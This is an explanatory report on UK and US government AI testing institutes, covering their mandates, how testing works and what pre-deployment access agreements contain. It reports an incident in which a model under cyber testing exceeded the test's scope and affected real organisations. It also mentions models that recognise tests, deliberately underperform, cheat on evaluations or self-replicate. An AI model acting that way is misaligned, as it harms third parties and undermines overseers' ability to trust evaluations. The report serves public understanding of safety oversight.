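# Government AI testing institutes and pre-deployment access agreements

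## What government AI testing institutes do

A government AI testing institute is a public body that examines advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections against misuse. It is best known for testing models before their public release. The company that develops a model gives the institute temporary access to an unreleased version, an arrangement usually called pre-deployment access. Officials test the model for a few days to several weeks and report their findings to the developer and to their own ministers. The developer then decides whether and when to release the model, and with what protections.

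Britain and the United States run the two best-known institutes. In both countries, developers give the institutes access to their models voluntarily, and the practice is now fairly routine. In May 2026 the American institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

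### The basic ideas

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ian Hogarth, who now chairs the UK's AI Security Institute, used the term this way in the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, from October 2023, when he explained why the first international summit on AI safety would concentrate on such models. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, and testers have to guess in advance which new ones will. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, describes using the amount of computing power that went into training as a proxy, since it tends to rise with ability, but acknowledges that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. Governments can test open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download the parameters, but usually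 only after public release.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The cheapest kind is a list of questions, with a second model grading the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. Other tests give the model tools and a task to complete. In a "capture the flag" task, it has to find something the testers have hidden in a target computer. On a cyber range, it has to work its way through a whole simulated network.

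The most expensive kind of test uses human participants. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of novices who simulate the core steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. The difference in their success rates is the model's "uplift". This is close to what a government cares about, since a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. But studies with human subjects are slow, and no institute can run one for every risk. The AI Security Institute therefore uses them to learn what level of ability is concerning, and uses cheaper automated tests to watch for models that reach it. It advises against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

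Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help. They include refusals that the model learned in training and classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets past all of these safeguards. A safeguard test measures how much skill and effort a hostile user would need to find a jailbreak, not how much damage the user could do afterwards.

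In red-teaming, people look for flaws in a model or its safeguards by trying to break them. For the British testers, an expert either takes a specific scenario, such as a particular crime, and checks whether the model will help with each step, or starts from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and sees how far the model gets. Both methods take a lot of expert time, so red-teamers cover less than automated tests do and usually try each scenario only once.

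Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. It matters because a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. Suppose a model breaks into a test machine on 5% of its attempts. A single test run will most likely fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of getting in at least once. Besides repeating attempts, testers rewrite prompts, adjust the model's settings, give it extra training, and build software around it that supplies tools and lets it correct its own errors. Tuning these methods on the same tasks used for scoring makes the model look more able than it is, so testers keep separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. In 2024 the institute thought it was still far from being able to claim that its tests drew out the most a determined user could get from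 a model.

Testers also ask for versions with reduced safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen gets the same score as one that cannot explain it. Only a model that can explain it needs a safeguard on that point, and a new jailbreak may defeat that safeguard. The British testers therefore want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version the developer plans to release. They can then measure ability on the first and protection on the second. According to NIST, American testers also frequently receive versions with reduced safeguards.

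### Who does the work, and in which role

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body with more than a hundred technical staff. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, under changes set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Its official name recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording follows a presidential order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Most of the centre's published work appeared under the older name.

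CAISI leads the unclassified tests, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, handles the classified ones. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Japan put its institute inside a government agency for information technology, Korea inside a state electronics research institute, and Singapore at a university. Canada's institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US center. France joined existing state bodies into a network called INESIA.

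These bodies fill at least four different roles, so calling them all "AI regulators" or "AI safety testers" causes a lot of confusion.

A *researcher* studies how to measure and reduce risks. This is the main role of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation. It gives out more than £15 million in grants and studies questions that aren't tied to a particular product, such as how people could keep control of an AI system whose aims differ from theirs.

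A *tester* examines particular models, as UK AISI and CAISI both do before and after release. The NSA has a narrower but more consequential role. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in June 2026. Under the Federal Register text, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials had settled the details of the tests by August, but that a White House official who spoke to Reuters did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results.

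A *standards-setter* writes down methods and practices for others to follow. This role suits CAISI, which is part of NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards and is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, contains ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to. The guidance covers training and evaluation before any release. UK AISI has also begun to work on practices for this period. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and proposes working with developers on best practice that could later feed into formal standards. It adds that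 the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

A *regulator* can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. Of the bodies above, the EU AI Office has this role over developers of general-purpose models. UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, only legislation would change that. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and UK AISI went without access for 17 days. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. The NSA can designate a model, but the executive order rules out treating that power as a basis for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

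The AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for tests to certify a system as safe, and saw its results as a snapshot of abilities and weaknesses. The tests have no pass mark, so a developer's announcement that a government institute tested its model does not mean that the model passed.

### Why have the state do it?

Most of the reasons the British institute lists in the same 2024 account support outside testing in general. An outsider can check a developer's claims, find holes in safeguards that the developer missed, and add to a young science. A good private laboratory could do all of this. The only listed benefit specific to state bodies is that they can bring national security information into the tests.

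That reason seems to me the hardest to answer.

To test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and who is attempting them. Much of that knowledge is secret, so a private auditor would struggle to get it. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

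Independence is the more familiar argument. Developers earn revenue by releasing models, and a bad test result can delay a release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presents the British researchers as free from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Independence also matters in choosing what to test, because a company could examine its model honestly and still leave out the awkward questions. The alternative now offered in Washington provides less independence. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a pledge to work with external auditors, but TechSpot noted that the companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

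Still, an institute that does not depend on a developer's revenue may rely on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model. This gives the institute a motive to stay on good terms, though that is not evidence that anyone has softened a result. Governments also have their own interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists, among the duties of the body that tests American models, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

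The remaining argument is that testing helps governments defend their own computer systems. These systems are old and sprawling, and governments want to know how a new model could be used to attack them before criminals find out. Executive Order 14409 combines its testing scheme with instructions to strengthen federal systems and set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. It also provides for government access to covered models for up to 30 days before a developer gives them to other trusted partners. When developers agree to this, the people patching flaws can start earlier.

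On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence of AI assistance in a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, his office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026). According to The Straits Times' summary, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Such a warning is useful to a prime minister whether or not any developer changes its plans.

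In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, drew a parallel with factory inspection. Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that it created a factory inspectorate in 1833 with just four inspectors. Those inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, but UK AISI has no equivalent right.

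### From mandate to release decision

A government first decides what the institute is for and which risks it should examine. CAISI, for instance, is instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute then negotiates access with each developer. It also needs people who can do the tests, computing power to run them, and systems secure enough to hold a company's unreleased product. UK AISI even gives code names to each main company and each testing exercise.

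Testers do much of the intellectual work before the model arrives. They work out how an ability could lead to real harm, choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous steps, and decide what to compare the results with. British testers also draft the report in advance, with the results left blank, because the release date may be close and they will have little time to reconsider.

Testing starts when the model arrives. The institute's 2024 plan had three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, including new attacks on the safeguards. A large jump in ability requires full expert red-teaming and perhaps a study with human subjects, which can take several weeks. The institute called this plan an ideal it had not yet reached.

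Testers then compare the scores with those of human experts, novices or earlier models, and judge what they imply about harm outside the laboratory. The findings go to the developer and, in Britain, also to national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public sees less, and often depends on the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that UK AISI would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent gaming of the tests. In the United States, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

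After testing, the developer decides how to respond to an institute's findings. It can repair a safeguard, delay the model, restrict who may use it, or release it as planned. Some developers have published frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards, and that tie test results to release decisions. If officials at UK AISI or CAISI think a developer has chosen wrongly, they can tell the company and their ministers, but their institutes have no power of their own to hold the model back.

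## How governments set and changed the institutes' mandates

An institute's mandate defines which risks it examines. The mandate determines much of the testing in advance, because an institute has to hire specialists and build its tests long before a model arrives. Specialists are unlikely to notice problems outside their fields. A team of virologists and hackers, for example, would probably miss that a model gives worse career advice to poorer students.

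No statute fixes the institute's mandate in either Britain or the United States. Ministers and officials wrote both mandates and have since rewritten them through speeches, press statements and executive orders. In the summer of 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, was still calling for Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

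### Britain

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. Ministers at first wanted it both to build up Britain's own ability to make and use large AI models and to make those models safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge that June and shifted its focus to testing models for dangerous abilities. Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and used it to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

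The founding document gave the institute the broad mission of minimising surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its testers were to study abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as biology and hacking, as well as the security of the systems themselves, loss of human control, and effects on society, including bias. In February 2024 the institute described a small test of whether language models gave different career advice to people from different backgrounds.

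Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the changes. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and the institute would partner with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks remained central to its work.

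Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping two subjects. Ten days later, he gave a fuller account in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) explained that the department itself would deal with bias, through its work on AI assurance and a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports ways of reducing discrimination. The institute had a new instruction to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from anywhere. Kyle also kept a subject that the new name might have seemed to exclude, the possibility that danger would come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them.

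The AI Security Institute's current mission statement mentions neither safety nor security. Its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...", and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. This is more modest than the earlier aim of minimising surprise to humanity, but it would still cover almost any test a minister might want.

Political language has meanwhile moved back towards safety. In October 2026 Narayan called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help private testing firms become trusted suppliers as well. They concede that this lies outside its remit as a security research body and would require a deliberate political decision. Even with a wider remit, the institute would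 have no legal power to obtain models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of this power among the gaps in British policy.

### The United States

The American institute started within days of the British one. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests and required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and put it inside NIST. Besides testing models, it was meant to work on standards for authenticating AI-generated content. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and published its first joint test with the British institute, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that November, according to a timeline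 by the EA Crux Project, an online reference work.

According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the developers' duty to report and removed the presidential policy that the institute had served, but it did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had created.

The institute did not take part in an AI summit in Paris that February, where Vice President JD Vance told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. News outlets reported the same month that NIST was preparing to dismiss around 500 recently hired employees, a group that included much of the year-old institute's staff. TechCrunch described being dismantled as the biggest risk the institute faced.

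The U.S. AI Safety Institute survived under another name. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Within a week, the U.S. Department of Commerce had dropped the word, and its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

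In the statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory, which seems fair.

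The list of tasks below Lutnick's remarks is much less dramatic. Besides making voluntary agreements and running unclassified tests, CAISI was to develop test methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The clearest additions concerned rivalry with other countries. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track which foreign systems were being adopted, and check them for hidden backdoors.

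Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned this outline into assignments, including 17 for CAISI according to the Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, keep those tests up to date, recruit leading researchers, and help prepare responders for AI incidents. It was also to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The US also dropped some subjects, though in a different document, as the plan had NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

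The current formal task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Did the two governments abandon safety?

The names and the speeches suggest that they did. The tests suggest it much less, at least in Britain.

While both institutes still had "safety" in their names, their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards, but not bias. When the British institute was renamed, Hogarth said that the focus "from the start has been on security". His statement omits the founding document's references to society, but it describes the institute's largest tests fairly accurately.

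In the year after February 2025, the British institute also kept testing for risks other than crime and espionage. In April it published RepliBench, a set of tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running there. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered loss of control, political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The institute thus continued some of its research on society after its name changed, but no longer focused on bias.

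The American record is harder to interpret. The June 2025 list does not mention the risk that an American model might escape its developer's control, and it uses the phrase "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" only about adversaries' systems. One of the centre's most prominent publications over the following year was a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But the centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, a standard worry among safety researchers, and its 2026 guidance on agents that break their operator's controls partly covers the risk missing from the list.

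CAISI also does most of its testing under private agreements, so outsiders cannot tell from its published evaluations what the unpublished ones examined. The available evidence therefore does not prove that the US abandoned safety testing, though it shows that the US stopped describing loss of control as part of CAISI's work.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "security", which officials use in two senses. Kyle meant protecting people from anyone who would use AI for weapons, hacking or crime. The Congressional Research Service, describing the American shift, gives a different example of security, which is protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. Its example of safety is making models follow human values. Most of what the institutes had tested under their old names was already security work in Kyle's sense, but testing whether a chatbot will help someone grow a pathogen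 hardly counts as security work in the American sense.

### The argument over narrowing

Kyle argued that people will only embrace AI if the government understands its most serious risks, and that an institute with a clear focus would understand them better. A stronger argument, which Kyle did not make, is that a government with a limited number of good testers makes best use of them by giving them work that nobody outside government can do. Universities and charities can already test a released model for bias, since that doesn't require access to state secrets.

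Narrowing the mandate also helped the institute politically in Washington, because an institute that emphasized Chinese models and cyberattacks was much easier to defend under the new administration than one associated with bias and misinformation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement posted by MacKenzie, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed CAISI as a bipartisan continuation of the institute's core mission. A year later, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked for more of CAISI's work, arguing in a letter copied to Lutnick and the director of the NSA that research by its experts makes American developers more competitive.

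The objections came mostly from groups that study AI's effects on the public. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told UKAuthority that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", and linked this to its refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It thought the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that themselves threaten national security.

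AI Now worries about a conflict of roles, because a defence ministry that wants to use a model has a reason to hope it passes, and the ministry's scientists now help to assess it. Kyle doesn't rule out such a conflict in his letter, though he describes the laboratory's job as assessing what models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses, which is very different from buying them.

Birtwhistle's complaint also raises a practical problem, because Kyle named two programmes that would take over the work on bias but did not say that either would see models before release. If neither does, people will mostly learn of unfair treatment by experiencing it. The order of priorities is defensible, since a developer can correct a biased model after release but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon. It would be easier to defend if someone had taken over testing for bias before release.

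### How hacking brought testing back to the White House

Some testing continued under Trump. Early in his administration, the centre worked informally with OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether models could hack or help with biological or nuclear weapons, Johnson reported for the news site CyberScoop. In 2026 the White House began to treat this work as important.

By early May, Anthropic had confirmed that it was talking to American officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to MeriTalk. CAISI's agreements with three more developers followed on 5 May, and NIST said the centre had renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded. It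 also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a much stronger measure than the old institute could have taken.

Mythos Preview may not have caused the May agreements, since the Action Plan had called for such tests ten months earlier. The June order is better evidence that hacking changed officials' minds, because it bases the decision to review a model on the model's cyber abilities. Hacking was also an easier subject for this administration than safety in general, because testers can demonstrate it on a real machine, it threatens the government's own networks, and it fits the instruction to concentrate on demonstrable risks.

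In September 2026, Trump still backed self-regulation by the AI industry, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The White House had still not published its testing framework that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly during the year. In April the commerce department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, then replaced him before he had finished onboarding. Sources told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the energy department's science office in Trump's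 first term, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. The department then suggested that it could name a permanent director within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, but the post was still vacant in early November.

Administration officials also told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has continued to issue guidance, and its website carries an assessment of a Chinese model that came out in mid-June, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) slightly overstates the change when it says the centre has stopped publishing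 its research. Still, the pause makes it harder for anyone outside government to check whether the tests match the mandate.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a task force under Clayton had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities. The deadline falls in early February 2027, counting from the date of that report.

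## What access agreements contain and how access is lost

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers decides who may test it. CAISI and UK AISI therefore negotiate with each company, and the agreements largely determine how much their testers can learn. Testers who have three weeks and a version of the model that never refuses will find things they would miss with three days and the public version. The two governments have announced their main agreements in press releases but have published very few of the details.

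### The agreements

The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, written statements of what the parties intend to do, usually without legal force. According to the Congressional Research Service, they gave NIST access to "major new models" from both companies before and after public release, but did not cover some frontier developers. Under the plans announced at the time, the institute would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and work with its British counterpart on feedback to them.

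CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson says the two partnerships are ongoing and "reflect updated MOUs". NIST's announcement doesn't list the changes.

The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. NIST says their wording leaves room to respond quickly as AI advances. This flexibility is sensible, since nobody in 2024 could have listed every test an institute would want in 2026. But it also means that even the full text might not show what testers received for a particular model.

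Britain has published more, though little of it concerns testing. The government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July, and announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in December. Large parts of these documents deal with AI in public services, investment and scientific research. The two memoranda are not legally binding and describe cooperation with UK AISI only in general terms. In a more concrete research agreement with the institute, Google DeepMind promised to share its proprietary models, data and ideas, and to study with the institute how to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. None of the published texts sets a minimum testing period or lists the versions of a model that testers will get.

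### Which models, and for how long

The phrase "major new models" leaves developers some room to decide which models count. The public terms don't specify whether it covers a modest update, a cheaper version of a flagship model, or a system that the company uses only for its own research. A rule tied to public release would also miss some of the most capable models, which are no longer released publicly. Anthropic distributes Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only through what it calls trusted access programs, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, so its agreements evidently cover some of these systems. But without a clear rule, testers may first learn of a model from its launch announcement.

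The White House's separate review process will apply only to closed models, according to an Axios report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and meant to share it only with companies that might take part, so outsiders will struggle to check its other terms.

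Access "before release" could last two months or an afternoon. NIST's announcements give no minimum length, and the window of up to 30 days in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months in the past. One person who had tested OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had become apparent only two months into testing.

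Testers with only a few days can still run automated question sets. When time is short, they first drop slower methods, such as expert red-teaming and studies with human participants.

The institute also needs to know which version of a model it is testing. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and this can change what the model can do and what it refuses to do. If an agreement promises access "before release" without promising the final version, or at least an account of later changes, the institute's results may be accurate only for a version that is never released.

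### What testers can see and change

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With "black-box" access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as a customer does. With "white-box" access, the tester can also inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. The paper treats documents about how the developer built and tested the system as another kind of access, because a tester can use them to find likely weak points.

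Any agreement to test a model must provide at least the ordinary interface. That is enough for testers to find many jailbreaks and run most hacking tasks, but failing to find a problem this way is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The next level of access is a version with reduced safeguards. CAISI often gets one, but NIST's announcement doesn't oblige developers to provide it every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the clearest recent British example. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute also deliberately gave the model internet access, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test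 and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

UK AISI no longer provides internet access as standard. The public terms do not specify who is responsible if a model that a government is testing damages someone else's computer.

Testers may also want to read a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model recognised a test or considered deliberately answering badly, although the written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. A tester who sees only the final answer has to guess why the model failed. NIST's announcements don't mention access to reasoning. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let UK AISI read the reasoning of a model that monitors conversations for safety, and that it had switched off some protections so the institute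 could test others separately.

Anthropic described similar access that month. It had given the British and American institutes versions of its models with different levels of protection, along with details of the safeguards' design and the scores that its classifiers assigned to requests. A tester who sees these scores can tell when an attempt almost worked and improve it much faster than an ordinary attacker, who learns only whether the classifier blocked the request. A jailbreak that the institute found in a week might therefore take an outsider far longer.

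Fine-tuning is additional training on a chosen set of examples. Testers can use it to bring out abilities that prompts fail to reach and to find out how easily someone could train away a model's refusals. Both matter if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or if someone steals the model. Neither of NIST's two announcements mentions fine-tuning. Testers who can't fine-tune a closed model have to estimate these dangers from open-weight models, which may behave differently.

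The two announcements also don't mention handing over weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. This would help a government keep secret test questions from the company, because questions put to a model on the company's servers normally pass through the company's systems. NIST says the agreements support testing in classified environments, but doesn't say how the model gets there.

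The argument against sharing weights is that each new copy could be stolen. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that even the companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from taking their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). As a compromise, Casper and colleagues suggested that outside testers run white-box methods through a secure connection while the weights stay with the developer. That seems the better default for most tests, though the company could see the testers' secret questions unless the connection also hid them.

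### Secrecy, ownership and publication

Developers want confidentiality because testers may see an unreleased product, the design of its safeguards and a list of its unfixed weaknesses. Confidentiality also helps testers, since a company that feared leaks would share much less. In its discussion of Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service points out that concentrating such details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

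The public terms don't show how long the duty of secrecy lasts, or whether an institute that finds a jailbreak in one company's model may warn a competitor. Permission to do so would be valuable because the same jailbreak often works on more than one model. Without it, an institute might have to stay silent while a second company releases a model with a flaw the institute already knows how to exploit.

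The parties also have to agree on who owns the questions an institute writes, the software it builds to let a model use tools, and the jailbreaks it collects. If the developer receives all the questions, they may end up in its training data, and a high score on its next model would mean very little. If the developer owned the tests, the institute might be unable to run them on a rival's model for comparison. Neither government's announcements describe the intellectual property terms.

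The American agreements of 2024 made no provision for publishing results, but some results are published in Britain. UK AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October alongside an independent report on the institute's website. The incident embarrassed both organisations, so the British arrangement clearly allows some bad news to be published. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic saw the August report before publication or could have asked for changes.

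A right to publish would prevent a developer from blocking an institute's reports, but the government could still block them. CAISI paused its public reports on model reviews in 2026 on the administration's instructions.

### When a test finds something worrying

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that AI companies were pressing the British government for details of its tests, including how long they would take and what would happen if testers found a risk. The companies had good reason to ask, because a serious finding a week before launch could cost them a lot of money.

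NIST's description of the 2026 agreements refers to "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no deadline for a company's reply and no right to retest the model after a fix. The omission of retesting may matter more in practice. Developers generally want to fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but a fix that blocks one wording of a harmful request may let a slightly different wording through, and an institute whose access ends with its report can't check whether it does.

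Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. This is good evidence that the access was useful, although the number alone doesn't show how many of the flaws the developers had fixed by launch.

### The promises at Bletchley Park

Voluntary access was in dispute almost from the start. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. At the end of the Bletchley summit that November, he said that governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release.

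The written statement from the summit's session on testing was not legally binding and set no timetable for handing over any particular model. Sunak could reasonably present it as an agreement in principle, but a company could also reasonably say that it had never promised to deliver its next model to a British laboratory by a certain date.

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given UK AISI access for testing. Anthropic had released its latest models that March, also without UK AISI testing them first. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

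The story shows that a prime minister's announcement had not produced a working procedure. Critics took it as proof that the companies had broken their word, which goes a little too far given how little the Bletchley statement specified. Access improved quickly for at least one company. In June 2024 Anthropic said it had given UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that UK AISI had shared its results with the American institute.

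### Meta

Two years later Meta was still outside the American system. On 23 June 2026 the New York Times, citing four people, reported that the Trump administration was pressing the company to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), The Next Web's summary of the story, reports that the administration pressed Meta by email and that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to the reviews, which it calls voluntary "at least in name".

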